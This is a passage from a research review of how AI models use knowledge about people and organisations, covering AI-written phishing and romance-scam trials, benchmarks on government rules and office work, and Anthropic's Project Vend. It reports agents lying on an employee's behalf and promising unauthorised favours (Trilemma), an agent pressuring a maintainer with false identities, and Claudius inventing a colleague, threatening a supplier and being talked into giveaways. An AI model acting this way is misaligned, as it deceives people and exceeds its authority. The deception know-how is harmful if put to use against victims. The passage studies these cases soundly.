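The raters were not the targets, so they could not tell whether the personal details were true. A typical message mentioned between 17 and 50 people, places and other named things, but only one or two details came from the target's posts. The model had invented most of the others from its general knowledge. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the models' advantage mainly to the social media context, because their lead over real phishing was widest for personalisation and the sender's credibility. But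 an invented detail would have worked as well as a true one on these raters.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had 180 American workers describe their own jobs, and GPT-4o used the descriptions to write up to eight simulated phishing messages for each person. Participants could therefore check the details against their own jobs. When GPT-4o was given only the person's workplace, its messages scored 56.6 out of 100 for convincingness, and participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When it was also given the person's name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project, the figures rose to 64.3 and 43.0%. Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing and only predicted what they would do, so the figures don't show how many would have clicked at work.

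The participants' explanations show how personal details can backfire. Of 329 comments about such details, a third were negative. One message mentioned lesson plans to someone who doesn't use them. Other messages failed because they arrived through the wrong channel. One participant would normally look for a document in Microsoft Teams instead of following an emailed link. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative. A new employee would probably learn within a week how colleagues share documents, but GPT-4o had only the facts that participants typed in.

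### Clicks

Two trials that sent emails and counted clicks seem to have conflicting results on how models compare with people at phishing. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people in and around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran their trial as part of a university's security training and reached 7,741 people.

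| Trial | Message | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| | One email by human experts, sent to their whole group | 54% |
| | Model-written, using a profile of each person | 54% |
| | Model-written, with human corrections | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic, written by people or models | 3.9% |
| | Model-written, using a profile of each person | 10.0% |
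| | Written by people for each recipient | 24.2% |

The model matched human experts in the 2024 trial, but people did more than twice as well as models in the 2026 one. The 2024 experts wrote one email for about 25 recipients, knowing little about them except that they were students or researchers, while people in the 2026 trial wrote to each recipient individually. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 trial. In the 2026 trial, Czybik and colleagues used only open models on their own computers, and they consider their result a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

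The 2024 trial was also small. With about 25 people per group, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates, so it adds no new evidence on this point. Still, models had probably improved by then. In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, which Czybik and colleagues describe, up to 44% of people clicked on GPT-4's emails and up to 79% on emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation.

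The 2024 trial leaves unclear how much personal facts helped. The researchers' software searched the web and found accurate, useful information about 88% of the people it looked up. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, about 40% in the AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. Yet the experts' single email drew as many clicks as the AI emails. Heiding and colleagues had built established principles of persuasion into the model's instructions, so the trial does not show that the model would have chosen them unaided.

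The 2026 trial separates the two kinds of knowledge better. Generic emails did equally badly whether people or models wrote them, so fluent writing and general knowledge of persuasion gave the models no advantage over people. Adding facts from a web search multiplied the click rate by about 2.6. But more facts did not keep helping, since the people who clicked most had a low to medium amount of public information about them. Those with long public records may be senior staff who are used to unsolicited email, or one relevant fact may be enough.

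Personal information about a target could make phishing much more effective even before language models existed. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment in which information from people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. Language models reduce the human time needed to use such information. When Heiding and colleagues researched four people and wrote to them by hand, each message took about 34 minutes, while their software required no human time.

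Older people lose a great deal to online fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 model-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, on fewer than 5% of the emails. The emails came from templates and did not draw on research into each person, so they must have relied mostly on general knowledge of what appeals to retired people.

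The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether human-written emails would have done as well or whether younger people would have clicked less. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Login details and money

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested the workforce of a large public university, about 9,000 people including student workers. In lateral phishing, the message comes from a colleague's hijacked account, so the recipient has a good reason to trust it. The researchers recorded who opened an email, who clicked and who entered login details. The last measure matters because a thief usually needs more than a click.

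Model-written emails were as effective as those by communications professionals. The two kinds did about equally well in one of the most effective scenarios, a message from a supervisor's account, and the model-written emails did significantly better in a scenario tied to current events at the university. Student workers clicked and entered details most often. In a questionnaire, 34 people who had entered their details mainly cited who the sender was, how relevant the message seemed and how urgent it sounded.

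The recipients' reasons suggest that the scenario mattered a great deal. The researchers designed the scenarios, including the appeal to a supervisor's authority, with information from the university's security team, so the model did not have to work out whom employees obey. The match with professionals shows that a model can write as well as a skilled person once somebody else has chosen the situation, but it is weaker evidence that the model could find the right situation in an organisation it doesn't know.

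Researchers cannot ethically defraud participants, so experiments provide less evidence about financial fraud. In the donation experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than professional canvassers, but people were giving part of a £1 bonus to a real charity, which takes far less trust than handing savings to a stranger.

### Trust over several days

In romance-baiting scams, the scammer builds that trust by befriending or courting someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the friendship stage with 22 volunteers. For seven days, each volunteer exchanged messages with two partners, believing both to be people. One was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. All the conversations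 were platonic.

The volunteers trusted the agent significantly more than the human partners on a combined measure from several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection, and was not statistically significant for reliability. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of its volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners.

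Those percentages correspond to ten people who installed the agent's app and four who installed the human partner's. On an exact test for paired results, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if all four of those people also installed the agent's app. One partner recommended a puzzle app and the other a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps.

Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks. The volunteers supplied the personal facts themselves as they chatted. The model mostly added attention, and volunteers described the agent as a good listener and sent it 70–80% of their messages. Some of this manner may come from post-training. Keeping people talking also did not require the agent to discover which fact would change a particular decision, the skill that o3 lacked in MindGames.

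The volunteers forgave serious mistakes. When the agent forgot one person's name and introduced itself twice, they accepted an ordinary excuse about being forgetful. Some briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

The human partners were a weak comparison because they lacked a scammer's months of practice and were doing this as part of their normal jobs. The volunteers had also agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The study shows that a 2025 model could keep up a week-long friendship with people who had agreed to talk to it, and perhaps that it could do so better than a briefly trained person.

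### What criminals use models for

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to take part. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies.

No insider reported that a model was running the whole scam, or the whole stage of befriending the victim, by itself. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for models, so the lack of full automation is poor evidence that models could not do the work alone.

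In one scam operation's division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and befriended them, largely by following written scripts. Senior specialists then took over to get the money. Insiders said this stage depended on reading a victim's emotions and responding to resistance as it arose. Scam operations have written down much of their method, where a model could learn it, but they leave the final stage to experienced staff, perhaps because scripts cover it poorly or because a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

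AI developers report criminal use as well. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that were using its models, and an Anthropic report on similar action against misuse of Claude. Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and a count of networks doesn't show how many people fell for a deception or how much the model contributed to it. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused to comply.

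### Success without deep understanding

A deceiver who can approach many people needs to succeed with only a few of them. If each recipient clicks with probability p, and their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one of n recipients clicks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In Czybik and colleagues' trial, recipients clicked on 3.9% of generic emails and 10.0% of personalised ones. At those rates, sending either 100 generic emails or 38 personalised ones gives a 98% chance of at least one click. An attacker who knows nothing about the recipients can therefore match the success of personalised emails by sending more generic ones.

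The personalised emails in that trial cost about three cents each, so sending more costs little. According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, about 147,000 older Americans reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or roughly $33,000 each on average. When one success is worth that much, an attacker can profit even if almost no one falls for the emails. Filters stop most phishing, but at the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, about 5% of attacks over 60 days got past them and led to an incident.

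Selection makes a scammer look more perceptive than he is. Romance scammers drop people who reply rarely, keep expressing doubts or have little money. If one person in 200 would respond to a certain approach and a scammer tries it on 10,000 people, about 50 will respond. Each of them may feel that the stranger understood them unusually well, while the 9,950 who would disagree are no longer talking to him.

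Evidence from real attacks is mixed on how much targeting matters. Bethany and colleagues describe an analysis of 113 million emails from 92 organisations, in which most attackers who had hijacked an employee's account sent generic messages and still compromised more accounts. Czybik and colleagues cite a security company's finding that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Both findings can be true, since generic messages may be enough to steal many ordinary passwords, while the most damaging breaches may require a particular person's access.

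Sending more emails helps much less when the attacker needs one particular person. At a click rate of 10%, a single email to the finance director fails nine times out of ten, and even a click doesn't get a payment approved. Repeated attempts also attract attention. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, when people would not open the link, they chose to report the message 28–37% of the time, depending on how personal it was. People probably report less at work, but if only one recipient in 20 did so, 100 emails would still produce about five reports. That may not matter to a thief who wants any employee's password, but an attacker who needs the director's approval without anyone noticing has to know much more about the director.

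## Knowledge of official rules and procedures

Governments publish their procedures so that people can follow them. Official websites explain who can claim a benefit and when a tax return is due, and charities and forums repeat the advice. A model can use a rule it learned in training or look one up while answering. It then has to apply the rule to the person asking, who may have left out the most important fact.

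### Answering from memory

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer questions about British government services without searching the web. Its dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 question and answer pairs, which a Qwen model wrote from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's website, in the style of people asking for advice online.

To score a model's answer, a small Llama model split it into separate claims and checked each one against the reference answer. Precision (P) is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them:

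F = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference contains four facts and a model makes six claims, three of them supported, then precision (P) is 0.5, recall (R) is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. Leaving out facts and adding unsupported claims both lower the score.

These are the results for seven of the 11 models when they saw no example answers first:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer |
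|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.80% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.20% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.40% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.37% |

The medians are higher than the means because most answers were good and a minority were very poor. No model declined more than 1.4% of the questions, so a user would get little warning of a poor answer. In one example from the Open Data Institute, where several of the researchers work, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Majithia and colleagues did not report scores by subject, so we don't know whether the models were better on tax than on immigration.

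The scores are only a rough guide to accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference, so it could score so high only if most of them counted as supported. Either it repeated claims or the Llama judge was lenient, although the researchers found that the judge agreed well with human checkers on a small sample. The reference answers also contain errors. In one published example, a refund usually takes three weeks but "can take up to 10 days".

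### One grant, several answers

Suppose a pregnant woman who receives Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, asks an assistant whether she can get a maternity grant. In England, according to gov.uk's page on the *Sure Start Maternity Grant*, she can claim £500 if this is her first child, and she must apply within 11 weeks of the due date or within six months after the birth. A fluent general answer would give these rules, but they would be wrong for a woman in Scotland, who cannot get this grant and has to apply for a Pregnancy and Baby Payment instead.

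The amounts below come from gov.uk and from Social Security Scotland's *Important changes to Best Start Grant Pregnancy and Baby Payment* (2026).

| Her circumstances | Payment |
|---|---|
| England, first child | £500 |
| England, has an older child under 16 | Usually nothing |
| Scotland, first child, before April 2026 | £767.50 |
| Scotland, first child, from April 2026 | £796.65 |
| Scotland, has an older child, from April 2026 | Usually £398.35 |
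| Scotland, from April 2026, older child born abroad before the UK government evacuated the family | £796.65 |

The last row depends on a rule that took effect on 18 March 2026. A model trained before then could not recall it, and would probably give the lower amount for a later child. Applications also open earlier in Scotland, at 24 weeks of pregnancy, so a woman who is 26 weeks pregnant can apply there but would have to wait about three more weeks in England.

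In the CitizenQuery-UK test, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start grant was available in Scotland. If a pregnant mother of one in Scotland received an answer that was correct only for England, she might conclude that she was entitled to nothing and lose nearly £400. Nothing in the wording would alert her to the mistake. To avoid it, an assistant has to detect that the answer depends on where she lives and ask her if she hasn't said.

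Eligibility can also depend on age. *Best Start Grant*, a guide to the Scottish payments by the charity Contact, explains that applicants under 18 qualify even if they receive no benefits. An assistant that first asked a 17-year-old in Glasgow whether she received Universal Credit could wrongly tell her that she didn't qualify.

### Looking up the rule

Search should help with recent changes and obscure exceptions if the model searches and finds the right page. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on 576 official web pages. The questions cover federal, state or provincial, and local government in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model has to select exactly the right set, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

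Ten models could search the web in up to three rounds and retrieve up to ten pages. Liu and colleagues also ran them with search disabled. The table gives the results for six models.

| Model | Accuracy with search available | Accuracy without search (approximate) | Questions on which it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 60.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 55.1% | 47.4% |
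| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 66.5% | 13.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 32.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | 42.7% | over 99% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score without search is high for such a strict test, which suggests that a strong model learns many published rules in training, although common sense must have helped it eliminate some options. Search raised accuracy by an average of 10 points across the ten models. Giving a model the top three results of a single search raised accuracy by less than one point, so much of the benefit probably came from rewording queries and searching again. Gemini 3 Flash rarely searched and scored slightly lower when search was available.

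Average accuracy with search fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on local ones, but differed by only about four points between the three countries. Liu and colleagues suspect that training data contains less text about local government. Models' use of search seemed to partly reflect this weakness. GPT-5.2 Chat, for example, searched on 19% of federal questions and 81% of local ones, and its accuracy was similar on both.

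Five volunteers with unrestricted search and no time limit averaged 92.7% on 150 of the questions. They came from the researchers' personal networks, so their score better indicates what a careful person can find than how a typical applicant would do. The test used models available in spring 2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

To find the cause of the errors, Liu and colleagues repeated every failed question with search disabled and the official page supplied. When the model then answered correctly, they checked what it had done the first time. On average, 34.5% of failures happened because the model had not searched, and 37.6% because it had searched but not found the official page. In about a quarter, the model had retrieved the page and still answered wrongly. DeepSeek V3.2 almost always searched, and in nearly half of its failures it had retrieved the official page.

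Supplying the page fixed more than 95% of each model's errors, but this result probably makes applying rules look easier than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the questions, and the researchers kept only those that a single page could answer, whereas a real claim may depend on several interacting rules. The models also did not have to judge which page was relevant in the repeat test.

A model can misapply even a short rule that it has just quoted. In Australia, a family may still get Child Care Subsidy for a child at secondary school if the child needs supervision and is either 13 or under, or aged 14 to 18 with a disability. Given the official page, GPT-5.4 repeated these conditions correctly but then chose the option covering any child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision, which would include a 16-year-old without a disability. It also left out the correct option for children aged 13 or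 under.

### New York's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. In March 2024, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* reported that the bot was telling employers they could take workers' tips and landlords that they did not have to accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz noted that, according to the city's own website, such discrimination against tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

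The city kept the chatbot online. Officials added warnings, improved some responses and seemed to limit the questions it would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

Reporters looked for mistakes and did not estimate how often the bot was wrong. The bot was also an early system, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. But they do show that a government's chatbot can give wrong answers about rules published on that government's official website.

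The British government has had better results with GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses Anthropic's Claude models and draws its answers only from gov.uk. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. Many of the remaining errors were answers that covered only part of a question. The assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope, partly because it can now ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that restricting the sources and asking about the user's circumstances can prevent many mistakes.

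Some answers are still wrong, and people may not check them. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in an earlier trial dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

### The official's decision

Someone who knows the rules perfectly may still be unable to predict an official's decision. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied public employees who deal directly with people, such as police officers, teachers and social workers. They usually have more cases than they can handle well, and their rules are too general to settle every case. To cope, they develop routines, such as spending most of their time on the clients who seem most likely to succeed. Lipsky argued that these routines and individual decisions become, in effect, the policy the public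 experiences.

Suppose a licensing office can waive a late fee for anyone with a "good reason". One officer might accept a cancelled train, while another might accept only a hospital stay. A model that has memorised the rule can identify what an applicant should argue, but it needs local knowledge to predict which argument a particular officer will accept. Discretion matters much less where the rules fix the outcome. For example, an official in Scotland cannot choose to set the payment for a first child at £600.

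Few studies compare models' predictions with officials' actual decisions. One of the closest, *Street-Level AI* (2025), had models rank homeless households by priority for help, then checked whether the households ranked highest had received intensive services, such as supportive housing. It measured how likely a model was to rank a randomly chosen household that received these services above a randomly chosen one that did not, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

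For single adults, Llama's rankings scored about 0.62 and DeepSeek-R1's about 0.52, while a standard vulnerability questionnaire scored 0.69. For families, the models and the official scoring tools all scored between 0.51 and 0.54. Caseworkers were supposed to use such scores when deciding who got help, so the scores' poor performance fits Lipsky's account. But the models were judging who should have priority, not forecasting what caseworkers would do. Who gets help may also depend on which places are free that week.

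Court rulings are easier to study because courts publish them. *ChJGBench* (2026), for example, checks whether the judgments that models draft in Chinese administrative cases reach the same outcome as the real ones, such as annulling an official's decision. However, a model tested on old cases may know what happened next. In an example from *TEMPO* (2026), a model was supposed to predict a US Supreme Court ruling using only information from before 4 June 2018, but it based its reasoning on two lower-court rulings and a petition from later that year. Judges also have more time for each case than benefits caseworkers do, and have to give reasons, so a model that predicts rulings well might not predict caseworkers' decisions well.

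Past decisions could help a model learn how an office uses its discretion. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided 65 requests under public policies, several times each. It approved 55% when it was given no earlier cases. It approved 74% when it was given three earlier cases recorded as approved although their facts favoured denial, and 6% when the three cases were recorded as denied although their facts favoured approval.

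A new employee might draw similar conclusions about how strict the office was. The results concern the model's own decisions, so they do not show whether it could predict an official's. The same tendency could also lead a model to repeat an office's past mistakes. But a model that responds to past outcomes could in principle learn that one office accepts cancelled trains as an excuse and another does not, even though both publish the same rule.

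## Working inside organisations

An employee learns how her company applies its own rules mostly by working there. Researchers and companies have begun to give similar work to language models, usually as agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal through a series of actions instead of giving one answer. An agent's results depend heavily on whether somebody gives it the relevant facts or it has to find them among thousands of messages.

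### Tasks that arrive with their context

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests models on the kind of work that professionals in 44 occupations deliver, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and attached the files needed. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, and newer models have probably scored higher.

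APEX-Agents, which the data company Mercor released in January 2026, leaves more of the searching to the model. Investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers set tasks inside folders of project files, and the model has to find the right documents and produce work that meets a checklist of requirements. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24% of the tasks on the first attempt. A month later, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about a third. These scores are not comparable with those from the other benchmark, which measures models against a person's work.

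Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCorp*, point out that both benchmarks still judge each piece of work in isolation. In a real office, somebody has to notice that a brief is needed, decide who should write it and collect the files. In the benchmarks, the expert who wrote the task has already done most of this. A high score on GDPval is good evidence that a model has learned what a competent brief looks like, which the written record covers well, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can work out which partner the brief has to satisfy.

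An older benchmark, TheAgentCompany, put agents inside a simulated software company with shared documents, a project tracker and an office chat, where they could message colleagues played by other language models. *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) reports that the best agent at launch used Claude 3.5 and fully completed 24% of the 175 tasks, scoring about 34% with partial credit. Scores dropped most on long tasks and on business, finance and administrative work. A 2025 revision of the original TheAgentCompany paper raised the best score to 30%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are now well behind the best current models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

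Milsom added 12 wealth-management tasks to the simulated company and wrote two briefs for each, one vague and one that specified things such as file locations and formats. The agent generally completed more with the specific brief. It had more trouble finding files and delivering results to the right place than doing the arithmetic. He tested mainly one agent on a small set of tasks, but the comparison is useful because both briefs described the same work. Some of what looks like inability to do office work is a lack of information that an experienced colleague would already have.

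### Noticing what needs doing

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without giving them a brief. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, simulates six months in a company. An agent acting for one employee gets access to that person's mail, chat, calendar, files and business systems on a given day. It must list the tasks the employee has yet to complete, then carry them out. The researchers score the changes it made in the workspace rather than its report of what it did.

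In one task, an engineer has to advise on which of three experimental training runs to adopt. Run B has the best result, but it was trained on more data, and a laboratory rule allows comparisons only between runs trained on the same data, so the right answer is run A. The agent has to spot the request among messages that need no action, check which data each run used, apply the rule and email the engineer's lead.

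A task the agent never finds scores zero, so the overall score is roughly the share of tasks found multiplied by the average score on those tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5, that gives 0.947 × 0.739, or about 0.70. The table shows results for six of the 17 models, averaged over three runs of the same 120 tasks. The last column gives the share of finished matters on the agent's list that the agent treated as still open.

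| Model | Tasks found | Score on tasks found | Overall score | Finished matters reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 0.739 | 0.698 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 0.676 | 0.654 | 9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.1% | 0.676 | 0.635 | 88% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.548 | 0.541 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.9% | 0.625 | 0.523 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 0.471 | 0.234 | 100% |

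Claude Haiku 4.5 would roughly double its overall score if it found every task and did the extra ones as well as it did the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol would gain almost nothing, because it already found nearly every task. But it ended 41% of its attempts by stopping to ask a question, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Of the tasks that agents wrongly listed as their employee's, 60% were requests that somebody had already answered and another 28% were requests to a colleague. Grok 4.7 reopened about 68 finished matters per run. This redundant work does not lower the overall score, but repeatedly answering last week's emails would soon annoy colleagues.

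Stopping to ask is also harder to judge than the scores suggest. Models commonly did so in the business systems, where two requests on the same day often concerned the same account. The models mistook these separate jobs for conflicting rules and asked which to follow. The researchers had authorised every change in advance, so asking could only lose points. A new employee with access to customers' accounts might well ask too, and her manager might prefer that she did.

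Some errors do reflect a poor grasp of what the other person wanted. In about a fifth of attempts at the document and messaging tasks, models sent things to the wrong place or people. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, shared a document with a man called Stefano and left out the three outside contacts who should have received it.

AutoBuddy-Bench cannot show whether an agent would pick up unwritten practices, because Chen and colleagues made sure that every request included the details that determined the right answer, such as the recipients. This makes the scoring fair, but it also means that the simulated company has no habits such as a second signatory signing whatever the first has signed.

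### Two colleagues who avoid a third

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gave agents a problem that office workers try hard not to discuss openly. Four employees let their agents divide two tasks over Slack, an office chat service. Bob, an engineer, has to do the first task, and Dan, a product manager, has to do the second. Each task also needs a data scientist, either Alice or Carol. Private messages show that both women avoid Bob because of his repeated harassment and sexist comments, and that neither has told the other.

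Alice's agent had only a broad instruction to handle the staffing without waiting for her approval, and it was not allowed to reveal or hint at anything she had shared privately. Dan's agent, which chaired the discussion, pressed anyone who declined a task to say what the actual obstacle was. Alice's agent could lie, reveal her reason, refuse to explain, or give in and put her with Bob.

The main experiment ran seven open-weight models ten times each, with one agent for Alice and one for Carol, for a total of 140 agents. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Nobody had told them to, so they had little difficulty inferring an unstated wish from old messages. Of the 135, 41 made false claims, for instance that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 offered a true consideration as though it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither, and most declined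 to explain. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

Confidentiality instructions greatly reduced disclosure. Without one, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. The figure fell to 29% with the ordinary instruction and to 1% with a stricter one. But the share of agents that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20% under either instruction. In a further test with the stricter instruction, telling five of the models never to lie on Alice's behalf did not reduce false claims.

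The way agents disclosed the secret tells us more about their social understanding than the lies do. They typically wrote something like "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me", usually in a channel that Bob reads. Before posting, they tended to check that the message named neither Bob nor an incident. But keeping a secret also requires a model to predict what its words will make someone else believe. The agents did not ask what a reader would infer, although they had all the facts they needed to predict it, including that Bob was the only possible partner on that task.

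Agents also exceeded their authority in small ways. Across the nine models in the study, 31 of 180 agents promised the other data scientist a favour their own employee had never agreed to, such as help with a review.

Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario and do not claim that the rates would hold in others. They also ruled out the sensible alternatives. A human assistant would probably phone Alice, or leave the decision to the manager after a private conversation, but the researchers told the agents not to hand the decision over. The deadlocks are therefore weak evidence about whether agents can staff a project. The careless hints are harder to excuse, since an agent could have kept quiet.

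### A shop in the office

Simulated colleagues are more predictable than real ones. In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The safety company Andon Labs stocked the fridge, and staff placed requests over Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and lost money.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and responded to some of its customers' interests, including one in tungsten cubes. It was poor at recognising what a customer's message meant for the business. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. People also talked it into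 giving discounts and free goods.

One employee asked why Claudius offered Anthropic staff a discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius evidently understood the argument, since it called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests, and also blamed missing tools and weak memory.

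Claudius misjudged its colleagues as well. It invented a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, and when a real employee there pointed out that Sarah did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out what caused this.

For a second phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports, the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5 and changed much of the set-up:

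- a database kept track of customers, suppliers and orders;
- the inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for an item;
- Claudius could browse supplier websites and collect payment before ordering;
- its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them;
- a second agent made clothing and other branded goods;
- a third, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive.

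Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most useful changes and compares them to the checklists that stop employees from repeating common mistakes. The chief executive helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it also tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

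Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up and the customers, who were staff, had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

People then tried better tricks. One person claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this and, after a further suggestion, announced that staff had elected an employee called Mihir as the real chief executive. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to employ people. Both agents were also ready to agree a price for onions months ahead, until a member of staff told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. The law is easy to look up and the agents had the means to do so, but they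 did not check.

Anthropic then let the *Wall Street Journal* try the shop. According to a reporter's account, published in Hebrew by Globes as *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, Claudius kept firmly to its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a giveaway. Another cited an obviously fake company rule. Claudius gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", and lost over $1,000.

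Claudius's customers were trying to fool it, on a scale that few shops have to cope with. But a new hire in a newsroom would probably work out quickly that her colleagues were teasing her. She would notice that the rule was convenient for the person quoting it and ask someone else, whereas Claudius tended to accept confident claims about the organisation as facts.

The vending machine project led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes one of these, an Andon Labs shop in San Francisco, where a Claude-based agent called Luna has $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. Andon Labs' founders call it an experiment to find where such agents fall short. The shop's staying open is weak evidence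 that Luna manages people well, since Andon Labs funded it and monitors every interaction.

### Learning practice from records

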